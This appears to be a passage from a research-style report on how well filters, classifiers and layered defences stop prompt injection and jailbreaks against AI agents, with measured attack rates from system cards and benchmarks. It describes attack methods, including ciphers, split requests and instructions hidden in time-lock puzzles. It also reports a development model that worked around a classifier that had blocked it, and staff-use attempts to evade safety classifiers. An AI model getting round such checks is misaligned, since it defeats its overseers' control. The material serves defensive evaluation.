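Few companies would pay someone to read 102 flagged emails for each real attack, and blocking them all automatically would lose thousands of genuine messages, so the operator will probably raise the threshold. The table shows how many more attacks the filter would then miss, assuming that the scores of harmless and malicious emails follow two bell curves of equal width, spaced to match the rates in the example.

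| False positive rate | False alarms | Attacks caught | Attacks missed | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 94 | 6 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 82 | 18 | 45% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 65 | 35 | 87% |

Real scores rarely follow a normal distribution, so the exact numbers are only illustrative. But a filter that catches 99% of attacks in laboratory tests may well catch far fewer when its threshold is set to keep false alarms tolerable in an office.

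The best threshold depends on what each error costs. An operator who wants to minimise the total cost should flag an email with score s when:

P(s | malicious) / P(s | harmless) > 9,999 × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a missed attack)

The number 9,999 is the ratio of harmless to malicious emails. In the bell-curve example, the left side equals 1 at the threshold in the first row, so that threshold is best only if a missed attack is 9,999 times as bad as a false alarm. That weighting may be reasonable if a false alarm wastes a few seconds and a missed attack empties an account. If a missed attack is only a hundred times as bad, the best threshold misses about nine attacks and raises roughly 460 false alarms.

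The harm from a false alarm depends on what the software does next. Adding a warning to the agent's context does little harm, while interrupting the clerk disrupts their work and may also make them less careful, as Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts suggests. False alarms are a bigger problem with agents because agents read many texts in one task. If a task involves fifty tool results and the filter has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each one, 39% of such tasks will contain at least one false alarm.

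### Detectors against an attacker who adapts

The 99% in this example also depends on attackers sending the kinds of email the developer tested. Nasr and colleagues used their automated search to measure what happens when they don't. They tested four injection detectors on a subset of AgentDojo: Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard, Google's Model Armor, and PIGuard, which was built by academic researchers. The first three columns of results are for agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

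| Detector | User tasks completed | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | Adaptive attack success, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

With Gemini, the search succeeded in at least 90% of scenarios against three of the detectors and in 71% against PIGuard. PIGuard also stopped every static attack, but with it in place the agent completed barely half as many tasks. PromptGuard hardly affected the agent's usefulness or the attacks, even the static ones.

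A modest false positive rate could explain why completed tasks fell from 74% to 39% with PIGuard. If an agent reads ten tool results per task, wrongly blocking about 6% of them would be enough to cause that drop. This is an estimate, because Nasr and colleagues don't report the rate per tool result. They found that the Protect AI detector sometimes flagged the secret an attacker was after as an attack and removed it. They excluded those scenarios from the detector's attack success rate, which may be why GPT-5 Mini's rate is higher with the detector than without it.

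With GPT-5 Mini, PIGuard lowered the attack success rate by 26 percentage points and Model Armor lowered it by 19, so the detectors help somewhat. The search also had an advantage because it could see each detector's verdict and confidence score. Still, human attackers in the team's competition produced 123 successful injections under the strictest setting.

Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to the text of the successful attacks, much of which resembled routine business content, with no obvious harm and no open attempt to override the user. A detector that flagged such text would also flag many genuine messages, and the detectors tested already had more false positives than the other defences in the study. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

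### Text that is false but looks ordinary

OpenAI compared filtering to spotting a lie without the facts, and reported in March 2026 that filters do not usually catch fully developed attacks. It gave no detection rates to support this, but a simple argument shows that the problem is real.

Suppose a supplier writes to announce new bank details, and a thief sends the same letter with a different account number. If the filter has no information about either account, it gives both letters the same score. Any threshold that blocks the thief's letter also blocks the supplier's. For letters like these, the filter's true positive rate equals its false positive rate, however large the filter is.

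More generally, for any filter that sees only the text:

true positive rate − false positive rate ≤ total variation distance

Total variation distance measures how different two probability distributions are. Here it is half the sum, over every possible text, of the absolute difference between the probabilities that a malicious sender and a harmless sender write it. It is 1 if the two kinds of sender never write the same text, and 0 if they are equally likely to write any given text. An attacker who imitates ordinary correspondence reduces this distance, which limits how well even the best possible text classifier can separate malicious from harmless text.

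More context can help a prompt filter distinguish attacks from legitimate input. If the filter has access to the account number the company has on file for a supplier, a thief's letter that gives a different number no longer looks the same as a routine invoice. But the filter still can't determine whether the supplier has really changed banks, so somebody has to confirm that with the supplier.

### Filters that withstood thousands of hours of attack

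Constitutional Classifiers are the best evidence that filters can work against attackers who adapt. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets a model to answer most forbidden questions in a subject. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more. Nobody obtained answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. One reported attack seemed to succeed only because a software error kept sending text after the filter had flagged it.

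The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude.ai, too much for a commercial product. The researchers then built a more practical version with a larger set of permitted topics and new thresholds. In an automated test on chemical weapons, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to less than 5%. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%.

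These results come from different systems. People attacked the prototype, which had the 44% refusal rate, while the practical version was evaluated on a static test. The test included kinds of jailbreak absent from the training data, so it measured generalisation, but no attacker had revised an attempt after seeing the practical version block it.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on filters with acceptable refusal rates. Against one system with separate input and output filters, testers found four methods that made the model answer all eight target questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. Finding one took an average of 27 hours. Some attacks succeeded because neither the prompt nor the reply looked harmful on its own.

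The researchers responded with an exchange classifier, a single filter that reads the reply together with the prompt. To reduce the compute this required, they then arranged filters in two stages. The first uses little compute and screens every exchange, passing suspicious ones to a better filter. In the final version, the first stage is a probe that reads the guarded model's activations as the model generates its reply.

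The table shows the number of high-risk findings, meaning attacks that got a system to answer more than five of the eight questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Compute figures are relative to the first system.

| System | High-risk findings | Testers' queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
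| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two stages | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 28% |
| Two stages with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The two-stage design makes the base-rate problem less severe. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. Nearly all of that traffic is presumably harmless, but a false alarm from the probe uses only some computing time, so its threshold can be low. The second stage combines the probe's score with that of a larger classifier, which helps because the two tend to make different mistakes. In a month-long trial in December 2025, the system would have refused 0.05% of traffic.

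The final version clearly costs less to run than the earlier two-stage system, but it is not clearly more robust. If the two were equally vulnerable, there would be about a 50% chance of testers making at most one high-risk finding in 198,000 queries. The bounty rules and questions also changed between some of the tests. Expert testers outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Cunningham and colleagues say that no defence is perfectly robust.

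Even so, 198,000 queries produced only one high-risk finding, whereas a search can break an injection detector in a few dozen.

### Why a forbidden subject is easier to filter than a payment

Anthropic's filters are larger than the injection detectors and took far more work to develop. The tests differ too, so comparing the rates directly would be unfair. But much of the gap also comes from the task itself.

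Detailed instructions for making a chemical weapon are dangerous whoever asks for them, so the evidence a filter needs is mostly in the text. A payment is harmful only if the payer didn't authorise it or the recipient isn't who they claim to be, and the invoice and tool call often don't include those facts. Even a filter for a narrow subject can block harmless requests on related topics, and Sharma and colleagues saw a more noticeable rise in wrongful refusals on chemistry questions. Similar errors on payment requests would affect more office email, because much more of it is about paying people than about chemistry.

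Disguise also hinders someone seeking weapons information more than a thief sending an invoice. The person seeking weapons information has to hide the subject from the filter and still get a correct, detailed answer. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on difficult science questions and found that two disguises attackers had used cut its accuracy from 74% to 49% and 32%. Making an invoice look ordinary doesn't hinder the thief, because it is also the best way to get paid.

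Attacks also differ in how many successes they need. Sharma and colleagues give a simplified model of a weapons project with many independent steps, where the attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. With ten steps, the chance of getting all ten answers is 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Payment fraud can succeed with a single tool call, so the same filter would let through 60% of attempts.

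The acceptable rate of wrongful refusals differs too. A developer may accept many to prevent help with a weapon capable of mass casualties, but an assistant that refuses to pay many genuine invoices is useless. Sharma and colleagues tested their filters only in a chatbot with preset questions and leave open how well they would work elsewhere. Their results are good evidence that filters can keep an agent from writing about a forbidden subject, but they give little reason to think a filter can recognise an unauthorised payment.

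### Outputs in disguise

Several researchers have tried to prove that some failures would remain with any filter of a given kind. Measuring one filter's failures cannot establish this, because a better filter might prevent them.

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, offer two such proofs. The first concerns filters that must judge what a computer program would do. Rice's theorem implies that if some programs have a behaviour and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behaviour. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. An operator can also refuse every program that the filter can't verify, though this produces more false positives.

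The second proof covers outputs of limited length. It assumes that:

- the model can apply any reversible transformation the user describes, such as a cipher;
- the user may know how to reverse it, and the filter doesn't know which transformation the user has in mind;
- the filter must treat a forbidden text as forbidden even after such a transformation.

For any forbidden output and any permitted one, some reversible transformation turns the first into the second, so the permitted output might be an encoded form of the forbidden one. A filter that has to rule this out must block every output. If it permits any, it can't prevent forbidden content from getting through in encoded form.

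The proof applies only to filters that must never err. A filter that accepts some errors can still block most disguised text, and an exchange classifier's input often includes the user's request for the disguise. Glukhov and colleagues reply that working out what a complicated request does may require running it. They accept that a model could be restricted to a list of approved outputs, which would make it safe but much less useful, and they recommend controlling who has access and monitoring what users do.

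The proof's assumptions fit some tool calls better than others. A payment service uses an account number exactly as written, so money sent to a disguised number won't reach the thief. An email body can contain any text, and its recipient may know how to decode it. The proof therefore applies to a filter on the office assistant's outgoing mail, but not to a check on the recipient's address.

Glukhov and colleagues also describe an attack that splits a forbidden result into harmless pieces and requests them in separate conversations. Even a filter that judged every output correctly would miss it, because each piece is permissible by itself. Stopping such an attack requires a defense that tracks requests across conversations.

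### Instructions locked in a puzzle

Reading the prompt more carefully doesn't always help, according to Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*. They prove that there are models for which no prompt filter can work if it runs much faster than the model and can't see inside it. The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a long series of calculations to solve. One such puzzle asks for:

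r^(2^t) mod n

Here n is the product of two secret prime numbers. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else, as far as cryptographers know, has to square r again and again, t times in a row. The proof combines this with a specially constructed model:

1. The attacker creates a puzzle and uses its solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction.
2. The puzzle and the encrypted instruction look like random numbers. The attacker uses them in place of the random numbers that a text generator needs to choose its words, so the result reads like any other innocent prompt.
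3. The model recovers the numbers from the prompt, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it.

A filter limited to far fewer than t steps can't distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, because doing so would break the puzzle.

The assumption about speed is realistic, since operators want filters that use less compute than the model they protect. But the proof shows only that a vulnerable model exists. Ball and colleagues had to design a model that looks for hidden puzzles, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. They argue that such weaknesses still deserve attention, because a flaw in Ethereum contracts seemed equally artificial until a thief used it to steal over $60 million in 2016.

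The theorem also doesn't cover a filter with access to the model's internals. The probe in Anthropic's newest system reads activations as the model works, so it might detect an instruction after the model has decrypted it. The theorem also assumes that innocent prompts vary a great deal, so it doesn't apply to an assistant that accepts only a few fixed requests, where an attacker has no room to hide a puzzle.

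A second theorem covers output filters, which can have more computing time than the model. For every model, Ball and colleagues construct another whose outputs look the same to any efficient filter but have harmful consequences. They hide the harm itself in a puzzle that only an imaginary judge, representing the real world, can solve. That assumption may suit a business plan whose effects nobody can foresee, but it doesn't suit a payment to the wrong account, which anyone with the right account number can recognise.

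### Continuity, utility and completeness

Some defences rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove that such a rewriter can't have all of these properties at once:

- Continuity: similar prompts produce similar rewrites.
- Utility: the rewriter leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- Completeness: every rewritten prompt is safe.

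They give each prompt x a risk score f(x) that changes smoothly from one prompt to the next, and call x safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. They also assume that the space of prompts is connected (it doesn't split into separate pieces) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

Since the space is connected, safe prompts come arbitrarily close to some prompt z whose score f(z) is exactly τ. The rewriter leaves safe prompts unchanged and is continuous, so it must leave z unchanged too. But a prompt with score τ is not safe, so the rewriter is incomplete.

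This guarantees a failure only at the threshold, where the output may be harmless in practice. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive rewriting, Bhatt and colleagues must further assume that the risk score rises faster near z than the rewriter can reduce it. They tested this on a map of 82 kinds of prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model. They predicted from their theorem that three kinds would remain unsafe under one smooth rewriter, and all three did.

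The continuity assumption matters most for prompt filters. A filter that blocks everything above a threshold is discontinuous, because a tiny change in the prompt can change the result from acceptance to refusal. The introduction of *The Defense Trilemma* lists input classifiers among the defences it addresses, but its scope statement excludes classifiers that block, along with output filters, training and human review. On the same map, a discontinuous rewriter that could swap each unsafe prompt for a safe one up to eight steps away replaced all 66 unsafe prompts.

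Real prompts are sequences of discrete tokens, so Bhatt and colleagues also prove a version for finite sets, in which a rewriter with utility and completeness must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every unsafe prompt with a standard safe message does this by design, without losing anything the operator wanted to keep.

The theorem assumes that each prompt's risk score is known, but a real filter has to estimate it from text that a thief may have copied from an honest supplier.

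## How the layers perform together

A company that expects its filter to miss some attacks can add layers before and after it, hoping that each layer will stop most of what the others miss and almost nothing will get past them all. Whether this works depends mainly on whether the layers miss the same attacks.

### Multiplying the misses

Suppose the office assistant's training, its input filter and its output filter each miss 5% of attacks. If the misses are independent, an attack that has passed one layer is no more likely than any other to pass the next. The share that passes all three is then 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.000125, or 1 in 8,000.

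Now suppose that 2% of attacks pass all three layers for a shared reason, and that the layers miss the other 98% independently. If each layer misses 3.06% of those other attacks, its overall miss rate is still 5%, and separate tests of the three layers would give the same results as before. But the share that passes everything is now:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0306³ ≈ 0.02003

That is about 1 in 50, or 160 times the rate under independence. For any three layers A, B and C, the rule is:

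P(all miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed) × P(C misses, given that A and B missed)

In the example, the three factors are 5%, 42% and 96%. The last layer catches 95% of attacks when a developer tests it alone, but only 4% of those that get past the other two. A fourth layer with the same weakness would stop almost no additional attacks. The developer can only discover this by testing each layer on the attacks that got past the others.

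Misses can also overlap even if no attacks are unstoppable. If half of all attacks have a 9% chance of passing each layer and the other half have a 1% chance, the average is still 5%, but about 1 in 2,700 attacks passes all three layers. These differences in difficulty make an attacker's success less likely than the simple formula predicts when the attacker tries repeatedly, but more likely when a developer stacks defences.

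False alarms accumulate too. If each layer wrongly blocks a different 1% of the clerk's legitimate work, the three together block nearly 3%. Each extra layer can therefore block almost as much additional legitimate work as it would on its own, while adding much less than its full security benefit.

### Why layers miss the same attacks

The simplest reason the layers fail together is that they all lack the same fact. If none of them has the supplier's real account number, they will all miss the false one in the thief's letter, however differently their developers built them.

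Similar training data is another reason. A developer may train both the agent and the filter on the same collection of known attacks, leaving both with the same gaps. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, because a larger collection may consist of the same attack repeated. Automation could reduce this problem or make it worse. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to find weaknesses in its other models before release. Such a system can search far more widely than people can, but if it supplied the examples for every layer, any attack it missed would be absent from every layer's training data.

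A developer may also use the same model as both the agent and the monitor that checks the agent's output. This is convenient, and the monitor has the easier task because it only has to judge the agent's action. But both copies have the same weights, so text that misled the agent may also mislead the monitor if the monitor reads it.

Even models from different companies share weaknesses. Gray Swan and its partners, including the UK's AI Security Institute and several model developers, built a benchmark of indirect prompt injection by collecting attacks from a competition and removing duplicates. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on 1,130 of these attacks, selected because they worked on many of the models tested.

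Attackers also end up selecting attacks that all the layers miss, even if they don't know why those attacks work. In the example with a 2% shared group, an attacker choosing attacks at random would need about 50 tries on average to get past all three layers, compared with 8,000 under independence. More than 99% of the attacks that got through would belong to the shared group, so the attacker could reuse whatever worked. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts raise the chance of detection. The office assistant's operator can make the search even harder by not revealing which layer rejected an attempt.

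In cases of overreach, an agent that treats a filter as an obstacle will itself look for actions the filter misses. Anthropic monitored its staff's use of Opus 5 and found attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, though a rate of 0.01% would still mean 100 attempts in a million outputs. In one case, a classifier wrongly blocked a development version of the model, which then worked around the classifier to finish its task.

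### What a filter catches after the model has failed

If a filter's misses were independent of the model's, it would stop the same share of attacks that would otherwise succeed, whichever model it protected. Anthropic's November 2025 results for its browser extension allow a rough check. An adaptive attacker had 100 attempts in each test environment, and the table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

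| Model | Model alone | Old safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The old safeguards lowered the rate by 22% for the two Sonnet models, but by only 5% for Opus 4.5, the most robust of the four. This would happen if some attacks are harder for every layer to stop, because a better model would block the easy attacks itself and leave the filter with those the filter is also likely to miss. The evidence is only suggestive, because the attacker adapted to each system separately and each figure comes from 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, too few to be sure that the old safeguards helped Opus 4.5 at all.

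The improved safeguards stopped at least 80% of otherwise successful attacks for every model, including most of the attacks that the old safeguards had missed. Whether several layers miss the same attack therefore depends on the particular layers, and a developer can sometimes close the gap by building a better layer.

### Adding mitigations to a robust model

Guo and colleagues tested what extra layers contribute when the model already resists most attacks. They took GPT-5 Mini and the more robust version they had trained on IH-Challenge, and gave each of them five mitigations:

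- repeating the higher-ranked instruction after the lower-ranked one;
- explaining the instruction hierarchy in the system message;
- an output monitor that scores, from 1 to 5, how well a reply follows the hierarchy;
- an output rewriter that revises the reply to follow the hierarchy better;
- generating four replies and letting a model choose the one that follows it best.

The monitor, the rewriter and the judge of the four replies were all the same model as the one they were checking.

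For the original GPT-5 Mini, repeating the instruction and rewriting the output both improved robustness but slightly reduced capability. The trained version gained little robustness from any of the mitigations and lost more capability. Some made it both less robust and less capable.

Guo and colleagues don't explain the reversal, but a calculation shows how it can happen. Suppose a rewriter fixes 20% of the replies that break the hierarchy and spoils 2% of those that follow it. The original model followed the hierarchy in 84.1% of cases on average, so the rewriter would fix 3.2% of all replies and spoil 1.7%, a net gain of 1.5 percentage points. The trained model followed it in 94.1% of cases, so the same rewriter would fix 1.2% and spoil 1.9%, a net loss of 0.7 points. As the model improves, a second layer has fewer errors to fix and more good replies to spoil. It will fix even fewer if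 it is prone to the same errors that remain.

Those tests used fixed attacks, and the monitor was more useful against attackers that adapted. Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacker model, rewarding it whenever the trained GPT-5 Mini broke the hierarchy. The attack success rate started low and rose during training. With the monitor in place, the rate was lower on all three groups of tasks, and the attacker learned much more slowly. An attacker that has to get past both the model and the monitor has fewer successes to learn from, even if the two are copies of one model.

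When the monitor was added to the trained model, human testers' success rate also fell, from 11.7% to 7.1% per assignment and from 0.4% to 0.2% per attempt.

These percentages correspond to about 31 successes in 265 assignments and 19 in 268. A difference that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the monitor had no effect, so the human results alone are weak evidence that it helped. The testers also made fewer attempts per assignment against the monitored system, averaging 43 instead of 52. The researchers counted any reply the monitor flagged as a failed attack, so the 7.1% doesn't measure how often the monitor would also block a good answer.

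Taken at face value, the figures mean that the monitor removed about 40% of the remaining successes. This reduction is useful, but far smaller than the 95% that a layer in the opening example would remove if its misses were independent.

### Measured rates for Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's system cards give the fullest published measurements of whole systems, with results broken down by surface, by number of attempts, and by whether safeguards were on. The table uses figures from the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 and shows the share of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded against the model. The model used extended reasoning in the coding and desktop tests but not in the browser test.

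| Surface | Attempts per scenario | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Coding | 200 | 0% | 0% |
| Desktop | 1 | 17.8% | 9.7% |
| Desktop | 200 | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Browser | 10 | 2.8% | 0.8% |

The safeguards were mainly classifiers that looked for injections and warned the model about them. On the desktop, they nearly halved the success rate of a single attempt, but an attacker who made 200 attempts still succeeded in more than half of the scenarios.

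In the browser, the 0.8% is three scenarios out of 389. An earlier set of safeguards let only one through. That difference is too small to show that the new safeguards were weaker, and they produced 15 times fewer false positives in real traffic. Anthropic chose the safeguards that interrupted users less, as most operators probably would.

A later model, Claude Mythos Preview, did much better. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a digest of Anthropic's results for the model, reports that a single attempt on the desktop succeeded 0.43% of the time without safeguards. It gives the same 17.8% for Opus 4.6 as the February card, which suggests that both models faced the same test. In the browser, attackers succeeded against Mythos Preview in 1 of 148 scenarios without safeguards and in none with them.

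### Measured rates for Claude Opus 5

The July 2026 card for Opus 5 covers four models on three surfaces. In the coding and desktop tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated system from Gray Swan that combines search, reinforcement learning and human insights. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario, while attackers in the browser test had ten. Every model in this table used extended reasoning.

| Surface | Model | Attempts that succeeded, no safeguards | Same, with safeguards | Scenarios broken, no safeguards | Same, with safeguards |
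|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Coding | Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Desktop | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Desktop | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% | 1.46% | 4 of 14 | 4 of 14 |
| Desktop | Mythos 5 | 0.82% | 0.46% | 4 of 14 | 3 of 14 |
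| Desktop | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browser | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 0.08% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Browser | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 0% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Browser | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

On the desktop, the safeguards were probes that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it. They reduced the share of successful attempts for all four models, by between 28% and 54%. But the total number of broken scenarios across the models was 16 with or without the probes.

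The results for Opus 5 show why. All of its roughly 15 failures in 2,800 desktop attempts came from one scenario, where about 7.5% of attacks succeeded. Even if that rate were halved, an attacker with 200 attempts would still succeed at least once more than 99.9% of the time. The probes help much more against an attacker who can try only a few times.

In coding, the same kind of safeguard reduced the total number of broken scenarios from 51 to 35. The rise from 8 to 11 for Mythos 5 is probably due to chance.

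The browser results are far better. Auto mode, which combines the probes with the classifier that checks outgoing tool calls, reduced the total number of broken scenarios from 172 to one. It stopped nearly all the attacks that had got past the models, which is the best evidence in the card that layers can have different weaknesses.

Anthropic says that the probes act on incoming data and the classifier on outgoing actions, "so that the two layers fail independently". The design does give the layers different information, since the classifier in Claude Code never receives the tool results. But a single attack may still defeat both layers easily. If a malicious invoice looks ordinary, the probe can miss it, and the classifier can then allow the payment because the clerk did ask the assistant to pay invoices.

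To measure whether the two layers fail independently, Anthropic would have to report how often each layer misses on its own and how often both miss together. The browser results include only the combined rate, and they don't show how often auto mode blocked legitimate actions.

The test's attackers may not have selected for attacks that both the model and auto mode miss, either. The environments contained attacks by professional testers. Anthropic says the attackers in these evaluations refined their attacks by interacting with the model, but it does not say that anyone refined them against auto mode.

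Users' attempts to misuse the agent get through more often. Opus 5 refused 89% of malicious requests in a Claude Code test and 93.75% of harmful desktop tasks. Those results are without extra safeguards, so a finished product with filters should block more.

### Why the surfaces differ

A difference in attackers accounts for part of the gap between Opus 4.6's 0% in the coding test and 78.6% in the desktop test, so the figures alone don't show how much more dangerous it is to operate a desktop. Opus 4.5 had resisted every desktop attack when it used extended reasoning, so Anthropic and Gray Swan built a stronger attacker for the desktop test. VentureBeat nevertheless presents the figures as the same attack moved from a constrained coding environment to a graphical one.

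The interface an agent works through probably matters too. A coding agent mostly reads text, in which software can mark exactly where a tool result begins and ends. A desktop agent sees screenshots, where a stranger's message and a genuine instruction from the operating system appear in the same image. It also has to follow some on-screen directions to do its job, such as a dialogue box asking it to confirm a change, so its developers can't simply train it to ignore them all. A desktop agent can also do harm in more ways, because it can open almost any program the user can.

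Risk depends on the model as well as the surface. Without safeguards, the attack success rate per attempt was highest on the desktop for Sonnet 5 but highest in the browser for Mythos 5, at 29.7%. The effect of extended reasoning also varies. It reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.8 from 17.4% to 7.0% in coding but raised it from 17.8% to 31.5% in the browser.

Differences between the attackers may explain some of this. Anthropic trained the coding attacker on earlier models and used it on the new ones, but trained the desktop attacker directly on the test cases. A model can do well in the coding test partly because nobody tuned the attacks to it. Anyone choosing a model for an office assistant needs the rate measured for that model on the same surface, with the product's safeguards in place.

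### Figures that cannot be compared

Changing the test can affect the measured failure rate more than changing the model. The table compares the share of scenarios in which the attacker succeeded when Anthropic tested the same model twice, with a stronger attacker or newer scenarios the second time.

| Model and setting | Older test | Newer test |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, desktop, extended reasoning, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 0% | 78.6% |
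| Opus 4.6, desktop, no extended reasoning, 200 attempts, no safeguards | 7.1% | 85.7% |
| Opus 4.6, browser, no safeguards | 2–3% | 80.4% |
| Opus 4.6, browser, with safeguards | under 1% | 7.4% |

*Prompt Injection Robustness* gives the newer browser figures, which make it impossible to judge progress by comparing browser rates from one card to the next. The rate was 2.8% for Opus 4.6 in February, while 63% of scenarios were broken for Opus 4.8 in July. Most of that difference probably came from the test rather than from a decline in Anthropic's models.

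Corrections to a benchmark cause similar problems. When Anthropic launched Opus 4.5, it reported that attackers in a Gray Swan test had a 63% chance of success within 100 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. In February 2026, after correcting grading errors and counting only indirect injections, Anthropic put the chance at 16.5% for the same model without extended reasoning. By July it had retired that benchmark because its models all scored too close to the maximum to be told apart. OpenAI reported the same month that its latest models had saturated commonly used robustness tests.

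The replacement, Gray Swan's newer benchmark, has 28 scenarios in which a successful attack causes irreversible harm, such as stolen data or an unintended payment. Attackers given 15 attempts had a 2.0% chance of succeeding at least once against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are more comparable because all the models faced the same attacks. But Anthropic tested the Claude models without added safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some. Anthropic also excluded Gemini 3.1 Pro because attackers had used it to develop the attacks.

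The 2.0% also comes from a fixed set of attacks selected because they worked on other models. It is a good estimate of how often attacks already in circulation succeed against Opus 5, and a lower bound on the success rate an attacker targeting Opus 5 could achieve.

### Newer models and independent tests

Some of the most useful figures for models released after Opus 5 come from outside the laboratories. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for 78 models. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, relaying TechCrunch, reports that two Google models did best on prompt injection. Attackers had a 2.3% chance of succeeding within 15 attacks against Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon. Anthropic's models were close behind, while Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL failed 94.3% of the time.

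The tracker uses version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so the 2.3% for Argon can't be compared with the earlier 2.0% for Opus 5 to judge which model is safer. The gap between 2.3% and 94.3% is much more informative because both figures come from the same test. A company that swapped its assistant's model for a cheaper one could lose most of its protection even if it kept every filter in place.

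Gray Swan also runs public competitions, which it relaunched in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes and a focus on agents (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). In a contest the following month, the success rate per attempt across 24 models ranged from 0.3% against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. These competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so the rates don't measure injection alone.

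Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts, a rate of 2.8%. All of the successes came from 1,179 of the 4,508 participants. The average rate per attempt therefore understates the danger from skilled attackers and overstates it for everyone else.

*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol scores of 99.99% against injections that come directly from the user and 97.13% against those hidden in outside content. These scores imply failure rates of 0.01% and 2.87%, a nearly 300-fold difference. This fits the general finding that models defend the top of the instruction hierarchy better than the bottom. The scores can't be compared with Gray Swan's rates without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. They also deserve less weight than figures from the system cards because they are taken from a news site's report.

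Companies that sell protection also publish tests, and they have an interest in showing that models are weak. *FrontierBreach*, from the security company PromptArmor, simulates long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and claims the highest attack success rates against leading models from every provider. PromptArmor also calls it the only known benchmark to break Gemini 4 Carbon, but Gray Swan's 2.5% attack success rate shows that others have broken it too. Both sets of results show that attackers have succeeded against even the best-scoring models, which matters more to a company choosing a defence than whether PromptArmor's benchmark is the only one to do so.

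### Is prompt injection solved?

The Decoder covered Opus 5's browser results in an article titled *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Seven months earlier, in December 2025, OpenAI had written that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

The claim about Opus 5 rests on one test, in which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios. The Decoder notes that this result applies only in Anthropic's own software with auto mode on. A developer who connects Opus 5 to a browser without those safeguards is using a setup in which 3.7% of attack attempts succeeded in the same test.

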